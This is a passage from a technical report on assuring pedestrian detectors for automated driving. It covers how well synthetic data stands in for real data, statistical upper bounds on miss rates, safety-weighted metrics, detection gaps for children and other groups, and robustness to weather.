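In closed-loop simulation, the detector's output makes a simulated car brake or steer, and the next image depends on what the car did. Fraunhofer's new platform for safety engineering connects driving software to CARLA, a widely used simulator, for this purpose. The transfer claim must then hold for whole sequences of images, and the simulated brakes, tyres and people must behave realistically. However, *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compares driving datasets and finds that the simulated ones lack naturalistic interactions or human-like decisions. If simulated pedestrians never hesitate halfway across or turn back, a low number of simulated crashes is weak evidence that the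 car is safe around real people who do.

### The datasets from KI Absicherung

Developers can render as many images as they need of near-accidents with children, which nobody can stage. Rendering also lets them change one factor at a time. If the detector finds a person at noon but misses the same person in the same scene at 19:00, the change in light must be the cause.

KI Absicherung's partners built a synthetic dataset for this kind of analysis. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank et al., 2022) describes its camera images, some with LiDAR point clouds, and its labels, which include two- and three-dimensional boxes and, for part of the data, each person's pose. Some scenarios systematically cover conditions the project considered relevant to safety or likely to reduce performance. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias.

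*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes in detail a second dataset, which Intel produced in the project. Intel's software places people, cars and trees at random according to rules, and records each person's distance, contrast and occlusion. One sample entry describes a person 70 metres away who is 98% hidden, with 6 of 315 pixels visible. An annotator would almost certainly overlook this person. The developer still has to decide whether to count it as an error if the perception system misses such a person, and KI Absicherung's published safety contract would exclude this case on both distance and occlusion.

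Grau and Hagn trained segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on different parts of the two datasets and tested them on real images from Cityscapes. Networks trained on a greater variety of virtual people performed better, but adding more images of the same few people did not help. For the class "person", the network trained on all of VALERIE22 came within 1% of one trained on Cityscapes. These results are good evidence for using the synthetic images in training, but they don't establish a miss rate, because a pixel-based score gives little weight to distant people.

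SynPeDS grew in stages, called tranches, and the network's performance on real images fell when the fourth was added. The labels were exact, but the developers had to choose where to place pedestrians, and Grau and Hagn report a strong bias in those positions in the fourth tranche.

### Simulating the camera

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real data to differences in objects, backgrounds, environmental conditions, scene composition and sensors. Sensor differences are probably the easiest to correct. Rendered images are too clean, so Intel's software adds noise, blur, the colour fringes a lens produces, and automatic exposure, with settings that approximate the Cityscapes camera.

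Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, reports that tuning a simulated sensor raised a segmentation network's performance on real images by more than 7%. He tuned the sensor with a measure based on the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. This measure predicted performance on real images better than the more common Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A developer should therefore choose a measure of realism by how well it predicts the detector's behaviour.

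LiDAR needs its own sensor model. In *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), a network trained on simulated point clouds learned a pattern in the strength of the returned pulses that was absent from real data. Synthetic data was still useful for training, since a network trained first on it and then on all of KITTI's real training data beat one trained only on the real data.

### What the transfer claim assumes

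In its strict form, the transfer claim says that the detector misses a pedestrian in the synthetic scene if and only if it misses the pedestrian in the matching real scene. A reviewer can break this down into five premises:

1. The synthetic scene could occur on a real road.
2. The description that links the two scenes contains everything that affects the detector. "Adult, 20 metres away, dusk" fits thousands of real images, and the detector may find the person in some and not in others.
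3. Whenever the detector misses the synthetic person, it also misses the real one.
4. Whenever it misses the real person, it also misses the synthetic one.
5. The agreement extends to scenes for which nobody has a real recording.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines fidelity mathematically and distinguishes similarity in the pixels, in the network's internal features, in its output, and in the safety concerns that the output raises. A synthetic image has the last kind, safety-aware fidelity, if the detector makes the same safety-relevant mistakes on it as on at least one real image with the same description. This definition excludes errors that cannot affect safety, such as a badly drawn pedestrian 200 metres ahead of a slow car.

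"At least one" is a weak condition. Suppose 100 real images fit a description and the detector misses the pedestrian in 99 of them. If it finds the pedestrian in the synthetic image, that image still qualifies because the detector also finds the pedestrian in the one remaining real image. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is one-sided. To rule out real misses, a test would have to require the same result on nearly all the real images that fit the description.

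A photorealistic image isn't necessarily a good test image. A detector is certain to produce similar outputs for two nearly identical images only if they differ by less than its tolerance around one of them, and that tolerance can be very small in a brittle network.

### Equal averages can hide different failures

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of matching scenes, each with one pedestrian, and the detector produces these invented results:

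| | Misses the synthetic person | Finds the synthetic person |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the real person | 10 | 40 |
| Finds the real person | 40 | 910 |

The miss rate is 5% on both synthetic and real images, but only 10 of the 50 misses in each set occur in both. The synthetic test therefore fails to reveal 40 of the real misses, which comparing the miss rates alone would not show.

The synthetic test is still useful for finding weaknesses, because a synthetic miss raises the probability of a real miss from 5% to 20%. It is far less useful for reassurance, because finding the synthetic person only lowers the probability from 5% to 4.2% (40/950). How closely synthetic and real results have to match therefore depends on what the developer wants to show.

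| Purpose | What must match | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Train the detector | Nothing in particular | Test the trained detector on real images |
| Choose between two detectors | The order of their average scores | Score several detectors on both kinds of data |
| Find weaknesses | A useful share of the synthetic misses | Repeat the failed scenes with real images or on a test track |
| Show that the detector rarely misses people | Individual failures, above all the real ones | Run the detector on paired scenes |
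| Test the whole car | Failures over time, vehicle dynamics and human behaviour | Compare complete manoeuvres with track tests |

None of these purposes requires images that look real to people, though realism may help with all of them.

### Experiments on paired scenes

In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues compared a segmentation network's results on individual pairs of real and synthetic images. They took the label masks of 500 real Cityscapes images, which give the class of each pixel, and used a generative network to turn each mask into a street scene with the same layout as the original. They then ran the segmentation network on both versions and measured how well its output overlapped with the labels.

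The scores on real and synthetic images had a correlation of about 0.7 for both people and cars. The correlation was only 0.40 for scores averaged over all classes in an image, or 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 images with automatic labels. A correlation of 0.7 is encouraging, but it leaves about half the variation in the real scores unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Correlation also doesn't measure whether the real and synthetic scores are at the same level. It would be 1 even if every synthetic score were half the real one.

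Rosenzweig and colleagues next trained a set of simple rules to tell from the network's output whether the input was real or synthetic. The rules did this easily, and did even better when they considered only the network's errors. The network evidently made different kinds of mistakes on the real and synthetic versions.

Cheng and colleagues made three synthetic versions of each of 90 KITTI images, one in the style of CARLA and two with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) guided by the edges or depth in the original. They then counted the nearby objects that a detector found in only one image of a real and synthetic pair. Even with the best settings for contrast, brightness and sharpness, the totals for three detectors ranged from 105 to 592, or 1.2 to 6.6 per pair. The best settings differed between detectors, so a developer who tunes a simulator to one network may have to tune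 it again after retraining. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings using the same 90 pairs and assumed, without testing, that they would also suit new scenes.

For a fourth version, they asked ChatGPT to describe each image and DALL-E 3 to draw a new one from the description. They found it difficult to control how many vehicles appeared and where, so they could compare only the miss rates for nearby objects.

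A much larger experiment comes from Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*. They rebuilt recorded drives through two South Korean districts in a simulator that already contained models of the local roads and buildings. Software replaced each recorded vehicle with a similar one from a library, and a diffusion model turned the renderings into realistic images. They then took three detectors trained on real images and measured their mean average precision, in per cent, on about 6,000 frames in each of the three forms:

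| Detector | Real images | Renderings | Images from the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The diffusion model made the images look far more realistic and reduced the FID from 101 to 13. Yet the detectors regained only 15% to 27% of the precision they had lost on the renderings. Part of the remaining loss comes from errors in the reconstruction, which placed the corners of the virtual vehicles' boxes an average of 0.57 metres from their real positions.

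The same images did much better as training data. FCOS3D reached a precision of 33.9% on real images after training only on the diffusion model's output, compared with 37.6% after training on real images of the same scenes and 6.9% after training on the raw renderings. Training on the generated images therefore gave about 90% of the precision that training on real ones did, but FCOS3D retained only 61% of its precision when tested on the generated images. A developer who saw only the training results might overestimate how good the generated images are.

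In another test, Lim and colleagues combined all their synthetic data with real images from other areas. DETR3D trained on this mix scored 51.0% in the two districts, compared with 48.8% when trained on real images from there. But the improvement came at longer distances. Within 15 metres, the range that matters most for emergency braking, precision fell from 86.9% to 84.7%. The diffusion model had also learned from real images of the two districts, so the method still required collecting data there. All these results are for cars, buses and trucks, and may not apply to pedestrians, who are smaller and change shape as they move.

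Generated images also weaken one of the main arguments for synthetic data, which is that its labels are exact. A renderer draws only what is in the 3D model, but a generative network can add things that the labels don't cover. One of the street scenes that Rosenzweig and colleagues generated contains a blotch that looks almost like a stop sign. If a network added something that looked like a person, the detector could report it, and the test would count this as a false detection. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the images.

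Neural rendering reconstructs a street from recorded images so that software can show it from new viewpoints. But developers can compare the result with a real image only at viewpoints the camera recorded. Agreement at those viewpoints does not show that the detector behaves as it would on real images when developers move the car or add a child.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, accept simulation results if the manufacturer shows that the tools are credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and its ODD. The manufacturer must verify that the software computes its models correctly and validate the models against physical tests.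 *Synthetic Data*, a page from the European research project AIthena, similarly calls for qualified simulation environments and engineers who know how to model sensors and validate models. It recommends using synthetic data cautiously and alongside real data.

These rules apply to the whole set of tools, so a reviewer has to check which quantity the manufacturer validated. A simulator may predict braking distances to within a few centimetres and still render dark coats so that they are much easier to detect than real ones. To support a claim about missed pedestrians, the validation has to include a comparison of how often the system misses them in simulation and in reality.

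Developers do not always compare a simulator with real roads when they validate it. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), they validate CARLA for its intended use by running scenarios repeatedly with a complete driving system and checking the results against pass/fail criteria. This establishes that the tests are repeatable, but involves no comparison with real roads. For SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system whose dataset has 4,928 simulated scenarios, the lack of such a comparison would matter only if someone wanted to extend its claims beyond the simulator.

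### When simulation can support a failure rate

Let s be the share of synthetic scenes in which the detector misses the pedestrian. Let a be the share of these in which it also misses the pedestrian in the paired real scene, and let b be the same share for the scenes in which it finds the synthetic pedestrian. The real miss rate is then s × a + (1 − s) × b. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this is 5% × 20% + 95% × 4.2%, or about 5%.

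A developer can measure s precisely by rendering millions of scenes, but measuring a and b requires real images, and b is the bigger problem. To support a limit of one miss in a thousand, b can be at most about 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 pairs in which the detector finds both the synthetic person and the real one, with no pair in which it finds only the synthetic one. A test on 3,000 real pedestrians without a miss would support the same limit without simulation.

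Simulation can reduce the amount of real data needed if real and synthetic results correlate strongly. When estimating an average, a correlation of 0.7 would cut the real data needed by about half. In the 1,000 pairs, the correlation between real and synthetic misses is only 0.16, which would cut it by less than 3%.

The scenes must also occur in the same proportions as on the road, or the developer must weight them to match. Fraunhofer recommends that a test set contain especially rare and difficult cases. These cases make the test set better at exposing weaknesses, but they mean that its unweighted miss rate does not apply to ordinary driving.

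A synthetic miss can discharge the sub-claim that a weakness exists once the developer has reproduced it with real images or with a dummy on a test track. Until then, it is still a good reason to investigate. A sub-claim about the absolute miss rate on real roads can at best be discharged under assumptions. The developer would need enough pairs of real and synthetic scenes from every important part of the ODD, a justified estimate of how often each kind of scene occurs, and the assumption that real and synthetic results also agree for scenes without a real counterpart. The published experiments on paired scenes provide far too little evidence to support a limit of one missed pedestrian in a thousand, so that sub-claim remains open.

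## Testing the detector and bounding its miss rate

A detector may find every pedestrian in a small test by chance. A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on the miss rate, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test result.

### From a clean test to an upper bound

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. It finds one pedestrian with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a test without misses would have a probability of only 5%:

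(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires 3/0.0001 = 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

The 95% means that a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing such a test without a miss. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough. If a developer tests 20 different detectors of this quality and keeps whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same problem arises when a developer keeps retraining a detector and repeating the test on the same images until the detector passes.

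Each miss raises the upper bound, to about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two. Two misses in 200 scenarios would match safe.trAIn's 1% target for trains, but the upper bound would be about 3.1%, so a test of that size would not show that the detector meets the target. The last column of the table uses Krook and colleagues' assumption of one incident with a pedestrian per 100 hours of driving.

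| Upper bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed with no miss | With one miss | Hours of driving with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 30 million |

Developers can collect encounters much faster if they count everyone in the braking zone, including people waiting at the kerb. They then have to assume that the detector finds someone who runs into the road as reliably as it finds someone standing still.

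### Why successive video frames are not independent

A camera that takes 30 images per second records 90 frames of a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds, so 30,000 frames may show only about 333 people. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, because the two images are nearly identical. In the extreme case, where all 90 frames of each person give the same result, a test with no misses supports an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/333, or 0.9%, rather than the 0.01% obtained by treating the frames as independent.

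Real detectors fall in between. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 90 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 frames are worth about 3,000 independent trials. But ρ can't be estimated from a test without misses, because there is no clustering of misses to measure.

It is safer to count each encounter as one trial and define failure, for example as missing the person in more than one of any five consecutive frames within the braking zone. Encounters can also be related. Forty people at the same bus stop share the light, background and camera, so a cautious tester might count them as one trial.

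### What average scores leave out

Mean average precision summarises a detector's performance over many confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one. The log-average miss rate, the usual benchmark score for pedestrian detectors, has the same problem. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings, which range from 0.01 to 1 false detection per image. If there were only two settings, with miss rates of 40% and 2%, the geometric mean would be 8.9%, which is not the miss rate at either setting. The setting with the lower miss rate may also be useless in practice, since one false detection per image means 30 every second at 30 images per second.

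These scores also ignore where an error occurs. According to *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), a detector that always reports a non-existent object directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mean average precision as one that reports it 30 metres behind. The nuScenes benchmark's score also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed, but it too ignores how far away the object is (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). One simple correction is to weight each detection by the inverse of its distance.

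### Weighting misses by danger

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance from the car, how close it would come to the car and how soon. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses the same model to compute a safety-weighted recall. If one pedestrian in the car's path has a weight of 0.9 and nine on the pavement have 0.1 each, a detector that misses only the person in the path has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 50%. If it misses only one person on the pavement instead, the weighted recall is 94%.

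*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also includes an object's speed, orientation and size and the damage a collision could cause, and combines all the factors into a single score. This makes results easy to compare, but a reviewer can't tell from the score which factor changed.

Other metrics look at the consequences of an error:

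- **Coverage of the object:** *USC* (2022) uses the share of the real object that the detected box covers, together with a ratio of distances. A box twice as wide as the pedestrian but enclosing all of them has full coverage, though its intersection over union is only 0.5. Tests with this metric revealed many unsafe situations that mean average precision did not.
- **Braking effort:** *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the peak braking that a missed object demands, and the speed the car loses because of persistent false detections. At 30 km/h, a car that first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres needs a deceleration of 1.7 metres per second squared. At 5 metres it needs 6.9, which is hard braking on a dry road and impossible on a slippery one.
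- **Effect on the plan:** The planner-centric metric from 2020 measures how far detection errors change the car's planned path. It penalises misses of near and fast-moving vehicles more heavily, but the result depends on the planner. If the planner does not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, as in the Tempe crash, it may treat a dangerous miss as harmless.

These metrics all help a developer choose between detectors or find bad errors. They are less useful for bounding the miss rate, because a weighted score is not a share of independent trials and the 3/n rule does not apply to it. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by sorting objects into levels of collision risk and reporting recall for each level, so a tester can still count misses and encounters in the most dangerous group.

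In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) scores clearly visible people separately in two such groups. The first covers the emergency braking zone for 30 km/h, which he sets at 24 metres, and the second extends from there to 48 metres, for 50 km/h. (His formula and parameters give 22 and 45 metres, but slightly larger zones do no harm.) If a box could match either a clearly visible person or someone hidden behind them, he assigns it to the visible one, reasoning that the car will already avoid that spot, which is reasonable unless the hidden person steps out to the side.

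Feifel also separates false detections near a real pedestrian, such as a box of the wrong size, from "ghost detections" unconnected to any real person. A ghost detection is more disruptive because it can make the car brake on an empty road.

### Confident errors

A car can respond to an error more easily if the network reports low confidence. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) therefore sort each result by whether it is correct and whether its confidence exceeds a threshold. They calculate the remaining accuracy rate, which is the share of all inputs with a confident, correct result, and the remaining error rate, which is the share with a confident, wrong result. The system switches to a fallback when confidence does not exceed the threshold.

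On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but this lowered the remaining accuracy rate to 75%. The system would have been in fallback mode for the other 23% of the images. A requirement has to limit both rates. The 95% remaining accuracy in the KI Absicherung example would permit any remaining error rate from 0% to 5%.

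Henne and colleagues tested image classifiers, which assign a class to every image. A pedestrian detector may draw no box around a person, which leaves no confidence score to compare with the threshold. Anyone who applies these rates to detection should count a person missed in this way as a confident error, since nothing would trigger the fallback.

### Who gets missed more often

A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Testers can compute miss rates by size and occlusion from the boxes and visibility labels already in many datasets, but someone usually has to add labels for age or skin tone.

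Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, did this for 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The skin-tone labels came from existing annotations of one American dataset. Li and colleagues then ran eight published detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, and averaged the miss rates. The figures come from the latest version of the study.

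| Groups compared | Miss rates | Gap in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.8% and 43.9% | 20.1 | Yes |
| Adults and children at night | 37.7% and 63.2% | 25.5 | Yes |
| Men and women | 20.3% and 21.5% | 1.2 | No |
| Men and women at night | 33.2% and 36.6% | 3.4 | Yes |
| Light and dark skin | 30.2% and 29.7% | 0.4 | No |

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* announced a gap of just over 7.5 percentage points against darker-skinned people, but that result has since changed, and an assurance case that still cites it is out of date. The new average of 0.4 points can also mislead, because it combines differences in opposite directions. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, three of them significantly, while three of the four pedestrian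 detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, though not significantly. A developer therefore has to test the detector that will go into the car.

The age gap is much more consistent. All eight detectors missed children more often, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the best overall, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors struggle with small bounding boxes, which would help explain the gap because children have smaller boxes. The gap would be no less dangerous, since a child has to be closer than an adult to appear equally tall in the image. Even a detector with equal miss rates at equal pixel heights would therefore find children later.

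Li and colleagues also suggest brightening dark images to make detection better and fairer. Their day and night images show different streets and people, so comparing detection results between them does not establish that brightening a given image would help. The developer would have to test this directly.

### How subgroups use up the data

Li and colleagues collected 20,115 age labels, but only 591 are for children. That is too few to support a strong claim about the miss rate for children, even if a detector found every one. The bounds in the table assume that each label is an independent encounter, which is generous. The last two counts were calculated from the published percentages.

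| Group | Labels | Upper bound if the detector missed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,115 | 0.015% |
| Children | 591 | 0.5% |
| Children at night | 71 | 4% |
| Children in rain | About 20 | 14% |

Small groups also make real differences hard to confirm. The average age gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it, but in rain the gap was no longer significant for three of the four pedestrian detectors. With about 20 children, a gap has to be very large to count as significant, so these results are poor evidence for Li and colleagues' suggestion that rain may marginally reduce bias.

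Testing combinations of attributes requires many more encounters. Three levels each of size, occlusion and lighting, with two each of age and skin tone, make 108 groups. Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 1,000 for every group takes 108 × 3,000 = 324,000 encounters, assuming the tester can find equal numbers for each. Each group's bound still has a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep the chance that any of the 108 bounds is wrong below 5%, each group needs about 7,700 encounters, or roughly 830,000 in total.

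Coverage figures can make a thin test set look better than it is. A dataset with one pedestrian in each of the 108 groups covers every combination, but a single successful detection only supports an upper bound of 95% on that group's miss rate. A reviewer should ask for the number of independent encounters in each group as well as the coverage.

Developers have to choose which groups matter most. Children in the braking zone deserve their own bound on the miss rate because the consequences of a miss are severe and the published results for children are bad. For other combinations of attributes, it may be enough to test each attribute separately and look for unusually high miss rates.

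Some important groups have no label, like the people on bicycles whom KI Absicherung's analysts found among the large figures with poor scores. But anyone who searches enough plots will find some group that scores poorly by chance, so the developer should confirm any weakness found this way on new images.

### What interpretability adds

Testing measures how many people the detector misses but does not show how it found the others. It may have recognised the people themselves, or it may have relied on their surroundings, as Zeller suspected of a network in safe.trAIn.

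Feifel's thesis tries to make the reason for a detection visible by building it into the network. One of his detectors converts each image patch into a list of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. Training moves the points for the same body part close together and away from everything else. The network then labels a patch as an arm because its point is close to the learned reference point for arms. Simple rules combine the resulting map of body parts with the pedestrian boxes, so the map, unlike a heatmap, contributes to the detector's result.

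Feifel proposes "assurance metrics" for the result. One metric compares the map of body parts with the correct map. Another builds on the silhouette coefficient, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance from a point to others of its own class and b is the smallest distance to another class. If a is 1 and b is 4, the coefficient is 0.75, which indicates well-separated classes. He adapts the coefficient because background patches can lie scattered between the clusters. A stricter version uses nearly the largest distance within a class and nearly the smallest distance to the background, so that a few badly placed points can't be averaged out.

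He also uses the structure to trace requirements, following DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. The network is required to separate body parts, and a reviewer can trace that requirement to the code that enforces it in training. But the lower layers are still trained weights, which nobody can trace this way.

Good scores could discharge a sub-claim that the network distinguishes body parts on the test images. They would help answer the defeater that the network relies on context, and a map that shows legs where there is no pedestrian box would help a developer diagnose a miss. But the scores don't change the 3/n bound. To use them as support for a low miss rate on new roads, a developer would have to show that networks with better scores miss fewer people there. Feifel cites earlier work that connects well-separated classes with better generalisation, which makes this plausible but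 doesn't quantify it. A person in a costume that hides their limbs would be a hard case for this method.

Feifel's GSN argument develops the branches on visible pedestrians, interpretability and the transfer from synthetic to real images. It lists robustness, uncertainty and the remaining detection errors as further issues without developing them, so it does not fully support its top goal.

### Where testing alone stops

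From tests alone, a developer can realistically establish a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for clearly visible pedestrians in a narrow ODD. Meeting the example argument's goal G6, a miss rate of at most 0.05% on labelled pedestrians, takes 6,000 independent encounters without a miss. That result would discharge G6 on the assumption that the encounters represent the streets in the ODD, which is the subject of goal G4 and still open. Unlabelled people still require the separate audit.

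A developer who can run a very large test could bound the miss rate at 1 in 10,000 for all pedestrians together, but hardly for each important subgroup. If children make up the proportion of pedestrians that Li and colleagues found, reaching the same bound for them would require about a million labelled pedestrians, unless the developer deliberately searched for children.

Testing alone is impractical for showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to collect the required 30 million hours, and retraining the network during that time would mean starting again. A claim this strong must also rely on other parts of the vehicle, such as a second sensor that does not fail in the same situations.

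## Claims of robustness to weather, sensor faults and adversarial patches

A bound on the miss rate holds only for conditions like those in the test set. Developers therefore often add that the detector is "robust", a word that can stand for three different claims:

- The detector still performs well under natural corruptions, such as rain, fog, blur and sensor noise. This claim is about an average over many images, so a tester can check it by sampling.
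- Small worst-case changes to pixels do not alter the result. This claim is about every possible change below a stated size, including changes that would practically never occur by chance.
- Nobody can hide a person with a printed pattern, whether worn or placed in the scene. Such a pattern can change its part of the image completely, but it has to work through a real camera, at various distances and angles.

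Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other two. A detector may cope with heavy random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. The claims are easy to conflate. For example, Hüger lists both AugMix, which addresses non-adversarial corruption, and a filter against attacks under "brittleness" in KI Absicherung's catalogue.

### Corruption benchmarks and severity levels

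*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early benchmark for testing object detectors on corrupted images. Its software applies 15 corruptions to clean test images, each at five severity levels. The corruptions cover noise, blur, digital effects such as compression, and weather effects such as snow and fog, but not rain. Developers may not train on any of the 15, because the benchmark measures how well a detector performs on unfamiliar corruptions.

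The main score is the average over all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 36.4 on clean street images from Cityscapes and 12.2 on the corrupted ones, keeping 33% of its performance. On PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler photographs, it kept 60%. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which makes the result a concern for detecting distant pedestrians. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), newer detectors (YOLO versions 9 to 11 and RT-DETR) also lose accuracy steadily as severity rises.

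The average can hide a complete failure. A detector that scores 0 at all five levels of fog and 40 in the other 70 combinations still averages 37.3.

Most severity levels also lack a physical unit, so nobody can compare "snow, level 3" with a weather report. Measuring how much the pixels change does not solve this problem. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog alters the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while one type of noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect.

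Fog can be described more precisely by its visibility. Foggy Cityscapes simulates fog with an attenuation coefficient β, and the share of contrast that remains at a distance d is e^(−βd). With β = 0.02 per metre, 64% of contrast remains at 22 metres and 5% at 150 metres. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so it is 150 metres in this fog. Faster R-CNN kept 51% of its clean score in this fog and 83% with β = 0.005. Engineers can write "visibility of at least 150 metres" into an ODD and check it on the road.

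### Current detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset. They tested the detectors, without further training, on real fog, snow, rain and night images from the ACDC dataset. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of four of the detectors in detecting people.

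| Detector | Clear | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 53.2 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| YOLO11m | 63.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 48.8 | 41.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 31.2 |
| DETR | 18.7 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

YOLO11m, the best of the models tested, missed 45% of people in clear weather, 58% in rain and 64% at night. These figures include small and distant people, so they do not apply to a braking zone, but the increase in rain and at night is large.

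Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by a robustness index, the average score in bad conditions divided by the score in clear weather. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, against 0.75 for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m detects people better than Faster R-CNN in every column of the table. DETR loses only 1% of its score for people in snow, largely because its score in clear weather was already low. An assurance case should therefore limit the miss rate in rain, and not just the loss compared with dry weather.

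Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses solely to the change in conditions. ACDC shows different streets from the clear-weather images, and they had no clear-weather images from ACDC for comparison. YOLOv8n's score for buses rose from 53.7% in clear weather to 65.6% in fog, presumably because the 23 buses in the fog images happened to be easy to detect.

The word "rain" can also cover very different conditions. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear images from BDD100K and tested it on the dataset's "rainy" images. It lost less than 1% of its score, but they note that many of these images show only a wet road. In rain on ACDC, the five detectors lost 21% to 27% of their score for detecting people.

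### Does artificial rain predict performance in real rain?

Real rain is hard to schedule, so developers add weather to clean images with software or spray water over a test track.

Michaelis and colleagues found that robustness gains on artificially corrupted images carried over only partly to real conditions. They added training images repainted in the style of various artworks, which makes a network rely less on texture. This raised Faster R-CNN's score by 41% on corrupted Cityscapes images, but by only 1% to 5% on real BDD100K images of rain, snow and night.

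Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared real and simulated conditions more directly. They recorded snow, fog and other disturbances in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 and applied published simulation methods to clean recordings. A camera-based detector trained on clean data achieved these average precisions for cars, in per cent:

| Condition | Real | Simulated, three methods |
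|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3 to 29.6 |

(A fourth method gave 38.8 in every condition, so it probably left the camera images unchanged.)

Simulated fog was much easier than real fog for the camera-based detector. A LiDAR detector, by contrast, scored 54.1 in real light snow but only 15.1 to 33.2 in simulated versions of it. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector will do at least as well in real weather as in simulation.

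The comparison is flawed because the real and simulated recordings show different scenes. One set of real recordings also has an offset between the camera and the LiDAR. This offset can't affect a camera-only detector, yet that detector scored 15.8 on these recordings instead of 38.8. Other differences, perhaps the streets or the shaking on bumpy roads, must explain the drop, and they may also explain part of the gap in fog. Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one, which is far too loose for a limit on missed pedestrians. They report no results for rain and no separate results for pedestrians.

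Software imitates some sensor problems poorly, such as blurred images. In the real recordings, the blur came from mist or dust after large changes in temperature, while the simulation used random noise. The cause of the blur also determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers a lens that mists over because its heater has broken, while ISO 21448 covers misting on an intact camera as a functional insufficiency.

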